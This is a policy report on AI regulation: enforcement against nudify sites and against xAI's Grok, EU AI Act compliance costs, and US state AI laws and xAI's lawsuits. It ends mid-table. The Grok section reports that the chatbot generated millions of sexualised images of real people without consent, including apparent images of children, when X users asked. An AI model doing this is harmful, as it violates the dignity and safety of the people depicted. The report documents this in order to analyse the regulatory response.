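Nudify websites use AI to remove the clothes from photographs of people, usually women and sometimes children. Individuals or shell companies run many of these sites, and "small actors" here means those operators. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, examined 85 sites in 2025 and estimated that together they might earn up to $36 million a year, an average of about $420,000 each.

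San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He sued under laws against sexual images made without consent and under California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The defendants included companies in Florida, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia, as well as 50 unidentified people, because the city didn't know who ran some of the sites.

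By June 2025, ten of the 16 sites were offline or no longer available in California. One defendant, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop running such sites. These results took ten months, which is fast for a lawsuit. The payment would be almost a quarter of annual revenue for a company that takes in $420,000 a year.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating another defendant, the British company Itai Tech, over its nudify site in May 2025. That November, it fined the company £50,000, plus £5,000 for not answering a request for information. Itai Tech had already blocked visitors from the UK. If it earned the average that Indicator estimated, the fines came to about 17 percent of its annual revenue.

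Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 under the Online Safety Act because its site lacked age checks to keep children away from pornography. The fine was not for making sexual images of people without their consent, the harm that most resembles the complaints about Grok. The Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so this fine was far below the maximum.

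### Operators who can't be found

Authorities have had less success with sites whose owners hide. In October 2025, a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, one of the best-known nudify services, after a classmate used it on her photograph. The company has a registered address in the British Virgin Islands, and reporters have linked it to people in Belarus. Her lawyers struggled even to deliver the lawsuit. Also in October 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the service to stop processing Italians' data, but the order is as hard to enforce as the fines on Clearview.

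A site that loses its domain name can also return under a new one within days, at very little cost, so ten closed websites may mean fewer than ten operators out of business. Character.AI, by contrast, had a publicly known name, staff and investors, and a great deal to lose from a lawsuit.

Individuals whom authorities can identify sometimes pay more than the companies. In September 2025 an Australian court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500, about £170,000, for posting sexual deepfakes of women online. That is more than three times what Itai Tech had to pay Ofcom. Rotondo posted images rather than running a tool, so the conduct differs, but his case shows that being small gives actors little protection once a court can identify them.

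The easiest way to reach hidden operators may be through the large companies they depend on. Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and that 54 used Google's sign-in system. If those companies cut off a nudify site, it loses customers even if no one knows who owns it.

### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs posted there. xAI owned both X and Grok. No nudify site is known to have operated so publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These totals are rough because the group extrapolated from a sample.

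Governments responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on 16 January. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January. In early February, French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris, and Britain's privacy regulator began investigating X and xAI.

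xAI limited image generation on X to paying users on 9 January. Five days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within about three weeks. The changes were incomplete, since reporters could still get Grok to produce such images in early February.

The first court order backed by a financial penalty came in March 2026, when an Amsterdam court told xAI to stop generating sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 for each day it disobeyed. By the end of that month, three months after the images appeared, no regulator had fined xAI or X over them.

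| Target | Action | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nudify sites | San Francisco lawsuit, August 2024 | 10 months | Ten sites offline or unavailable in California; Briver paid $100,000 |
| Itai Tech | Ofcom investigation, May 2025 | 6 months | £55,000 in fines; UK visitors blocked |
| ClothOff | Italian order, October 2025 | Immediate | Hard to enforce |
| xAI | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 | About 3 weeks | Lifted after xAI made changes |
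| xAI | Dutch court order, March 2026 | 3 months after the images appeared | €100,000 a day if xAI disobeyed |

Public pressure thus changed Grok much faster than San Francisco closed the nudify sites. A government that wants to stop xAI knows whom to contact, and the company loses users and advertisers if a country blocks it. xAI could also change its product and stay in business, whereas a nudify site has no other product to sell if it stops undressing people.

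The small operators fared worse at first only in fines. Ofcom took six months to fine Itai Tech, a small company with a simple violation. Cases against X tend to take longer. The European Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, which X then challenged in court. That case concerned issues such as misleading verification badges, but it gives some idea of how long a large company can delay a penalty.

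xAI also had the means to fight individual victims. Ashley St. Clair, a writer, sued the company in New York in January 2026 over sexual images that Grok had made of her. xAI countersued, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas. An anonymous nudify operator doesn't need lawyers for this, because it can simply not reply.

### The EU's new ban

The Grok scandal helped persuade EU lawmakers to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse. They added the ban to the AI Act in 2026, and it applies from 2 December that year. It covers tools built to make such images and general tools without reasonable safeguards against making them, so it can apply to both a nudify site and Grok.

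The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but small firms face whichever is lower. A nudify company with €1 million in revenue would therefore face at most €70,000, slightly more than Itai Tech's fines in Britain. That limit makes sense for an honest startup whose image generator has a weak filter, but it's a poor deterrent for a company whose whole business is illegal, unless regulators also take the site offline.

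The duty to have safeguards also falls on small developers who never meant their tools to make such images. A startup with an image generator will have to build or buy filters and test them, and part of that cost is fixed. An operator hiding behind a shell company can avoid the cost by ignoring the rule.

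## The EU AI Act: who must comply, at what cost, and what relief small firms get

The EU AI Act bans sexual deepfake tools, but most of its duties fall on two groups: companies, many of them small, that make or use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring, and the few companies that train the largest general-purpose models. The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties but not the duties for general-purpose models.

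### High-risk uses

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, not on the size of the company behind it. High-risk uses include hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and identifying people by their faces. The category also includes AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a sandwich shop chain that screens job applicants' CVs with AI. The software's developer is the provider, and the chain is the deployer.

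Providers have most of the duties. They must manage risks, check their training data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. They also need a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for doing this consistently. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, and tell workers that it is in use.

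A small firm can become a provider without training a model. If a ten-person startup turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the provider's duties pass to the startup. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then requires the chatbot's developer to help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A frontier developer can put that ban in its terms of use. Suppliers of models for high-risk systems must still agree in writing what information they will provide, but a startup has little bargaining power.

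Some firms will try to stay outside the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes ways to do this without clearly breaking the law, such as adding a human reviewer so that a product arguably no longer meets the definition of an AI system. Firms with good lawyers are more likely to find these methods and to judge whether they are legally safe.

### General-purpose models

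Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then also evaluate the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A startup that lightly adapts someone else's model normally takes on none of these extra duties.

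The threshold excludes nearly all small actors, but the cost of reaching it has fallen. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about seven million chip-hours. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, that costs about €14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, though the figure excludes staff, data and failed attempts.

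Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the major technology companies have endorsed it, but Meta has not. Much of the cost of following it is probably fixed, since a developer needs evaluators and security staff whatever its revenue. If the work cost €5 million a year, an invented figure, it would equal 0.5 percent of a €1 billion training budget but 36 percent of a €14 million one. The duties for the largest models spare most startups, but the burden relative to budget could therefore be greatest for the smallest developer above the threshold.

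### Where the 17 percent comes from

Critics often say that the AI Act adds 17 percent to the cost of AI. The figure comes from a study for the European Commission by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, finished before the EU had settled the law's text. They imagined an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and listed the tasks needed to meet five proposed requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight and accuracy. They estimated that these tasks would take about 343 hours a year, which at €32 an hour comes to €10,977. Extra staff, security tests and data added €18,300. The total, €29,277, is 17.2 percent of the development cost.

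That percentage applies to a high-risk system whose developer would otherwise do none of this work. Renda and colleagues assumed that by 2025 companies would be doing about 36 percent of it anyway, which lowers the extra cost to €18,629, or 11 percent. They also assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. Averaged over all AI development, the extra cost is then between 1 and 2 percent.

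Almost as soon as the study came out, a 2021 DataGuidance headline, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, mistakenly applied the figure to all AI investment. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) concluded that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the Center had probably multiplied 17 percent by all expected AI investment.

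The study's higher forecast puts EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025 at about €182 billion, and 17.2 percent of that is €31 billion, the Center's figure. The study's own total for the same years is €2.4 billion, because it counts only high-risk systems and leaves out work that companies would do anyway. Adding certification costs brings the total to €4.4 billion, a seventh of the Center's figure.

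The estimated total rises in proportion to the share of systems assumed to be high-risk, which is 10 percent. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned that assumption in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, arguing that the law's definition of high risk was expansive. CEPS accepts that researchers could reasonably dispute the figure. But even if the true share were 20 percent, the law would add about 3 percent to total AI spending, not 17 percent.

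The 17 percent figure could be too low for an individual small provider. The study leaves out sales lost while waiting for certification and fees for outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms rely on more than large ones do. It also compares a yearly cost with a one-time development cost, so keeping a product compliant over several years on the market could cost more than the percentage suggests.

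Some later papers cite the figure without its original conditions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gives it as up to 17 percent of an AI system's total expense, which would include running the system as well as developing it. Yew and colleagues apply the cost estimates to AI models as well as systems, though Renda and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the duties that lawmakers later added for general-purpose models.

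### Where the €400,000 comes from

The other popular figure, a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business, comes from a separate estimate in the same study. It covers a company with 100 employees that sets up a quality management system from scratch and brings one high-risk product to market. The one-off costs are €193,000 to €330,050, and upkeep adds €71,400 a year, for a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450. Renda and colleagues took these numbers largely from one expert, a Mr Cobbaert.

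They then estimated the cost for smaller companies by treating about half of the set-up costs and all of the upkeep costs as fixed. Their formula gives the results below. The row for ten employees is a new calculation using the same formula.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €2,600–4,000 |

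A company with ten employees would pay more than six times as much per employee as one with 100. This is the regressive pattern critics describe. It follows from the assumption about fixed costs, which nobody has yet been able to check against what companies actually spend to comply with the Act.

Tech Monitor reported that the Commission has called the €400,000 figure overstated. Commission staff also argued that most companies that make AI already have a quality management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). But even with an existing system, a 50-person company in the study would pay €159,000 to €202,000 in the first year. That includes €62,400 a year for maintaining the system, which Renda and colleagues think such a company spends anyway. Excluding maintenance, the extra cost is about €97,000 to €140,000. A new startup is also less likely than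 an established company to have such a system.

A better objection is that the estimate includes outside audits that most providers won't need. Of the uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve an outside assessor. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, can do its own assessment. Without the audit fees, the cost for a company of 100 people falls to between about €187,000 and €287,000, which is still a large sum for a startup.

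### A trade group's survey

More recent figures come from companies that want lighter rules. The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, Britain and the US. It reports that European and British firms each lose between $109,000 and $375,000 a year because regulation delays AI products. These figures cover the GDPR and competition law as well as the AI Act, whose high-risk duties don't yet apply.

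Most of the loss was calculated rather than reported by firms. The group multiplied a typical firm's yearly operating expenses, $1.75 million, by the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays and two further assumptions. The result is $313,000 in lost savings for a year's delay. But the calculation leaves out how much the firms save, which was 8.9 percent of costs in the same survey. Including it reduces the lost savings to about $28,000.

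The survey's direct answers are more useful. In Europe and Britain, 58 percent of developers reported launch delays due to regulation, compared with 44 percent in the US. That suggests a real difference, but a much smaller one than the group's headline figures imply. It also doesn't show whether small firms fare worse than large ones.

### Relief for small firms

The Act has no general exemption for small providers of high-risk systems, but it includes measures meant to make compliance cheaper for them. The EU defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and at most €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. The 2026 amendments extend much of the relief to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 staff and at most €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets.

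The extension covers the firms that seem to need it most. In US data from Trebbi and colleagues, compliance took up a larger share of the wage bill at firms with around 500 staff than at smaller or larger firms.

Both groups can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and outside assessors must accept it. Authorities must also scale the quality management system they expect to the firm's size. The amendments let every small and medium-sized enterprise use a simplified version of that system, which was previously open only to companies with fewer than ten employees. This change could matter more than the simplified form, because setting up the system makes up 30 to 40 percent of the first-year cost in the 2021 estimate. How much firms save will depend on what regulators accept, since the amended law still requires the same "degree of rigour".

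Small firms also get priority and normally free access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests its product under a regulator's supervision. Eguiluz and colleagues point out that a firm that follows the agreed plan in good faith faces no fines under the AI Act for what happens during testing, though it remains liable for harm to other people. Each EU country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In a country that waits until then, a startup with a hiring tool would have only four months of supervised testing before the high-risk duties begin.

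Assessors must also charge small firms lower fees. The makers of most listed high-risk systems get nothing from this, because they assess themselves.

### How the fine cap works

The relief on fines is easier to measure. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A firm with €5 million in turnover therefore faces at most €150,000, while a firm with €20 billion faces up to €600 million. According to Orrick, special penalty caps now also cover small mid-caps.

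| Annual turnover | Which limit applies | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million (small firm) | Lower | €150,000 | 3% |
| €150 million (small mid-cap) | Lower | €4.5 million | 3% |
| €200 million (large firm) | Higher | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €20 billion (large firm) | Higher | €600 million | 3% |

The maximum is heaviest, relative to turnover, for firms just too big for the relief. The GDPR has no such cap for small firms.

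On a literal reading, the cap means that a startup with no turnover can't be fined for breaking the high-risk rules, even if investors have given it hundreds of millions, because 3 percent of zero is zero. Authorities could still order it to take the product off the market. The lower cap doesn't extend to general-purpose models. For developers of those models, whatever their size, the Act as adopted in 2024 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a small developer could face a fine larger than its yearly revenue.

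### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of products developers build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT and Grok fit that description. A startup that builds on another company's model answers to national authorities instead. The AI Office can demand information, inspect a company's premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines, including repeated penalties. It can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules. If national authorities ask it to act, it has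 four months to tell them whether it will.

Central enforcement by the Commission avoids one weakness of the GDPR, under which Ireland's regulator handles most of the cases against the largest companies. It also spares frontier developers from dealing with 27 national authorities over the same chatbot. But it can be slow. The Commission took two years to fine X under the EU's law on online platforms. At that pace, a case opened against a model developer in August 2026 would lead to a fine in August 2028, before any appeal.

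### Who gained from the delay

The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Duties for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

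The official reason was that the technical standards were late. Standards turn a vague duty, such as adequate accuracy, into steps a company can follow. *Making digital regulation work*, published by the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, counted about 35 planned standards and estimated that an organisation needs six to 12 months to adopt one. It described the original timetable as unrealistic for most organisations, especially smaller ones. Without standards, each firm would have had to pay for its own interpretation of the law, which large firms can more easily afford.

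Small providers therefore gained the most relative to their revenue. On the 2021 estimate, 16 months without upkeep saves a company about €95,000, which is 1.9 percent of annual turnover for a firm with €5 million and less than 0.001 percent for one with €20 billion. Companies of any size that had already paid for their compliance systems by July 2026 saved much less than those that had waited.

Established vendors probably gained more financially. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A vendor with a popular hiring tool could avoid the cost well into 2028, while a startup launching a new product then would have to pay it from the first sale. The advantage may not last long, because software changes often. For systems meant for public authorities,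 it ends in August 2030 at the latest.

Frontier developers gained less directly, because their duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They got four extra months to start marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market, and they may sell more to companies whose high-risk duties were postponed. The delay most clearly hurts people such as job applicants, who must wait another 16 months for protection against faulty screening software.

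## US state AI laws: small firms' costs and a large developer's lawsuits

The EU has one AI Act for 27 countries, but in the US each state can write its own AI laws. Business groups say the differences between these laws hurt small firms most. Their best-known example, a startup called PerceptIn, incurred most of its documented costs abroad, before any state had a general AI law. Colorado passed the first such law in 2024. xAI sued to block it, and five weeks later, in May 2026, the state replaced the law before it had taken effect.

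### The complaint about differing state laws

In a US Chamber of Commerce survey reported by CIO Dive, 65 percent of small business owners worried about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology. That share was 14 points higher than in 2024. The survey measures worry rather than actual costs, and the Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to intervene. Jordan Crenshaw, who works on technology policy at the Chamber, estimates that California's new privacy and cybersecurity requirements cost small businesses nearly $16,000 a year. That is about half a percent of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $3 million.

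The stronger argument is that such costs add up. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Tanenblatt, 2026), a Fortune opinion article by two colleagues at the law firm Dentons, gives the example of a hiring tool. Its maker would have to handle bias testing in California, impact assessments in Colorado and independent audits in New York City. If ten states each required $16,000 of separate work, a firm with $3 million in revenue would spend more than 5 percent of it on compliance.

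The total would be lower if one audit or document satisfied several states. A coffee shop with customers in one state follows only that state's rules, so the problem mainly affects startups that sell across the country. Trebbi and colleagues found higher compliance costs at firms that operate in several states.

The App Association (2025) instead adds up potential fines, reaching a total of $1.02 million for one firm. Colorado's 2024 law allowed fines of up to $20,000 per violation, and the total assumes that every state and the District of Columbia copies that law, that the firm violates it once in each, and that all 51 impose the maximum.

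### Where PerceptIn's $344,000 went

PerceptIn made small self-driving vehicles. According to Tanenblatt, it budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulation but paid more than $344,000 per deployment project, and it has since gone out of business.

The $10,000 and $344,000 figures both come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023). Wu was PerceptIn's chief operating officer and Liu its chief executive. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the $10,000 was the budget for one pilot in a European city, which ended up costing $200,000, while the $344,000 is an average across projects, three of which the paper describes.

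| Place | What the money bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| China | A site for simulating traffic and demonstrating the vehicles to officials | $300,000 a year |
| A European city | 400 days of staff time on a safety plan for 40 scenarios | $200,000 |
| Japan | Promotion, marketing and preparation to win officials' confidence | $500,000 over more than two years |

The three sums average about $333,000, which is close to $344,000, but Wu and Liu don't explain how they calculated their figure. None of the three projects was in the US.

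State AI laws can't have caused these costs. The European city invited PerceptIn in late 2018, and the paper appeared in January 2023, 16 months before Colorado passed its law. The company was mostly trying to get permission to run driverless vehicles, which can injure people. It spent some of the money on safety work that a careful company would have done anyway.

PerceptIn did have trouble in the US. State and federal governments gave little guidance on driverless services, so the company had to approach each city separately, and its test data from California did not help when it applied in Indiana (Wu and Liu, 2021, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape*). This supports the complaint about duplicated work, although the cause was a lack of common rules rather than too many AI statutes. In the 2023 paper, Wu and Liu called for a global standard and an expert agency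 modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

They also wrote in 2021 that regulatory work took up 42 percent of PerceptIn's annual budget, against an average of 13 percent at software companies. This is better evidence of a heavy burden than the $344,000, but software companies seldom need a permit to put a vehicle on the road. Tanenblatt gives no reason for the company's closure, which would have come almost three years after the 2023 paper.

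The Fortune article also credits "Harvard Kennedy School researchers" with finding that a tripling of fixed compliance costs turns a startup's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. The source is *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, which people at PerceptIn wrote for Kennedy School Review, a student journal. It simulates an imaginary startup with $2 million in revenue, whose fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000. The "tech giant" in the comparison has only $20 million in revenue, and its margin falls from 22 to 20 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't measure what any real law costs. The Fortune article also repeats the disputed 17 percent estimate from the EU.

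### Colorado's first law

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 24-205*, usually called the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks it carried. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact and tell people when AI helped make a decision about them.

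According to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the requirements for a risk-management programme, an impact assessment and a public statement on their website. They lost this exemption if they trained the system on their own data. An employer with 30 staff that bought a hiring tool could qualify, but not if it tuned the tool on records of its past hires. The employer also had to make an impact assessment available to consumers, HR Dive reported, so it depended on the vendor to supply one.

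The exemption did nothing for small developers. A ten-person startup that sold a hiring tool had the same duties as a large software company.

The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) proposed many changes to the state's AI law, including a wider exemption for small deployers. Lawmakers couldn't agree on a revision and only postponed the law from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In 2026 they replaced the law and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

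### xAI's suit and the enforcement pause

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. It made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The main one was that the law violated free speech by pushing developers to build the state's views on subjects such as racial justice into their models. xAI also argued that the law was too vague and burdened trade between states.

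The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, the first time the federal government had joined a suit against a state AI law. It argued that the law pressured companies to consider race and sex to avoid unequal results, and that it wrongly allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. Weiser agreed that day to temporarily halt enforcement, and a federal magistrate judge approved the terms on 27 April, 18 days after xAI sued.

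Accounts differ on whom the pause protected. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that Weiser had agreed not to enforce the law against xAI. A Justice Department official quoted by NTD said Colorado had agreed not to enforce it against "ANY AI company".

The official was right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from starting enforcement or an investigation against anyone, not just xAI. It covers alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so the order protected small firms as fully as xAI. But a small firm that relied on a summary like Cooper's might have kept paying for compliance work it could have put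 off.

The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. xAI has to request its injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and it had not done so by 16 November 2026. If the order stands, Colorado can't penalise violations of the new law during its first weeks, and perhaps for months if the court is slow to rule.

### The replacement law

Lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026 and passed it by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duties aimed at discrimination and focuses on telling people how automated systems affect decisions about them.

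| Duty of deployers | 2024 law, fewer than 50 staff | 2024 law, larger firms | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme | Exempt, with conditions | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Exempt, with conditions | Yes | No |
| Notice to the people affected | Yes | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |

If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable". The deployer must also keep records for at least three years. The new law's definitions and duties contain no exemption based on number of employees, so these requirements apply to a firm with five employees as well as one with 5,000.

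Colorado ended its exemption for small deployers, but they lost little because the state also abolished two of the three exempted duties for everyone. Larger deployers gained more because the old law had required them to carry out those duties. Small developers also gained, since they now mainly have to give customers documentation, instructions and notice of important updates, which should cost much less than a programme to prevent discrimination.

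Frontier developers can avoid most of these duties. The new law excludes a general chatbot if its maker doesn't market or intend it for such decisions and the terms of use forbid using it for them. A startup that turns a general model into a hiring tool takes on the developer's duties. The EU AI Act shifts responsibility in much the same way.

The maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation. Levi and Ghaemmaghami explain in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that until 2030 the attorney general must first give firms 60 days to fix any fixable violation that wasn't knowing or repeated. This may help small firms most, because they are more likely to break a rule they didn't know about.

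It is hard to say how much the new law will cost small firms. Weiser's office has published no numerical estimate, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The office says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. The Chamber objects that this statement doesn't bind the office, and wants at least a year between the final rules and the first duties. A small firm may have to guess how far it can rely on the statement, because it may lack the lawyers a large firm can consult.

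### Other reasons for the repeal

Colorado's leaders had doubts about the 2024 law before xAI sued. Polis and the technology industry had called for changes since he signed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In December 2024, BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, proposed a line-by-line rewrite. Rocky Mountain Voice reported that Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress asked lawmakers in May 2025 to delay the law until January 2027.

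President Trump then criticised the law in his December 2025 executive order against state AI rules. In March 2026, a month before xAI sued, Polis released a proposal to remove the law's requirements for bias audits and detailed risk-reduction plans. His office said both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it. Representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the original law, expected a rewrite before June.

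The replacement follows the main points of Polis's plan, so Colorado would probably have weakened the law without the suit. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think lawmakers were probably responding to the suit, the Justice Department and the president's order. The suit may have added urgency, since three earlier sets of proposals, from BSA, from Polis's group and in SB25-318, had produced only a five-month delay. But lawmakers also had a deadline, because the session was about to end and the old law was due to take effect on 30 June.

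Critics had said that the 2024 law put a disproportionate burden on small companies. Many of the groups that said this also represented large companies, and the version that passed did not exempt small firms from its main duties. Lawmakers may have thought the remaining duties were light enough that small firms didn't need an exemption.

### xAI's suit against California

xAI has had less success in California. A state law known as AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the data they used for training. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it, and Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025) reports that xAI had not shown that the law would expose trade secrets.

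The judge wanted more specific evidence and criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI had the resources to supply details of its own data, though it may have feared revealing the information it wanted to protect.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief in July defending the case for transparency, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The law remains in force in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic moved to comply with it, so xAI's decision to sue reflects its own priorities as well as its budget. A summary of training data is also cheap for a frontier developer to produce, and the main cost may be what competitors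 and copyright owners learn from it.

### What small firms get from xAI's lawsuits

A company that can show a law threatens it directly can ask a court to block enforcement before it is fined. xAI paid $405 in filing fees for the Colorado suit, so nearly all the expense was legal work. A startup could rarely justify paying for six constitutional claims against a law that might change before it applied. It could join a trade association that sues on its members' behalf, but would have less say over the arguments.

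Small firms can benefit from a large developer's lawsuit without paying for it, as they did in Colorado. But their benefit there depended on the terms that Attorney General Phil Weiser accepted. xAI's complaint asked the court to stop enforcement only against xAI, and in 2025 the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to issue injunctions that protect people who aren't parties to the case. If Weiser had fought the suit and lost, the injunction might have covered only xAI. Small firms could still have cited the ruling, but they might have had to bring their own suits to get the same protection.

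xAI also chose its arguments to suit itself. Its main claims concern speech and discrimination, and winning on them would not make the remaining duties cheaper for a startup. A small firm that sells a fairer hiring tool might even lose if the suit succeeds, because customers would have less reason to pay for protection against bias.

Uncertainty about Colorado's law also cost money. A vendor that prepared for the law to begin on 30 June 2026 may have paid for work that the new law doesn't require. A large company can reuse some of that work in other states or in Europe, but a startup that sells only in Colorado can't. Firms that waited avoided the expense but risked being unprepared, because the repeal became certain only in mid-May, less than seven weeks before the deadline.

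## Frontier safety laws in California and New York: who is covered and what they require

Colorado's first AI law gave small developers no exemption, but the safety laws since passed in California, New York and Illinois leave out almost all of them. These laws concern catastrophes that the most capable models might cause, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, not everyday uses such as hiring. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is the only one of the three in force so far. One of its aims is to track serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

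### SB 53's two thresholds

SB 53 covers only "frontier developers", which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the computing alone for such a model costs roughly $140 million.

How much a covered company must do depends on its revenue. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a company can't avoid the threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales.

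| Duty | Over 10^26 operations only | Also over $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
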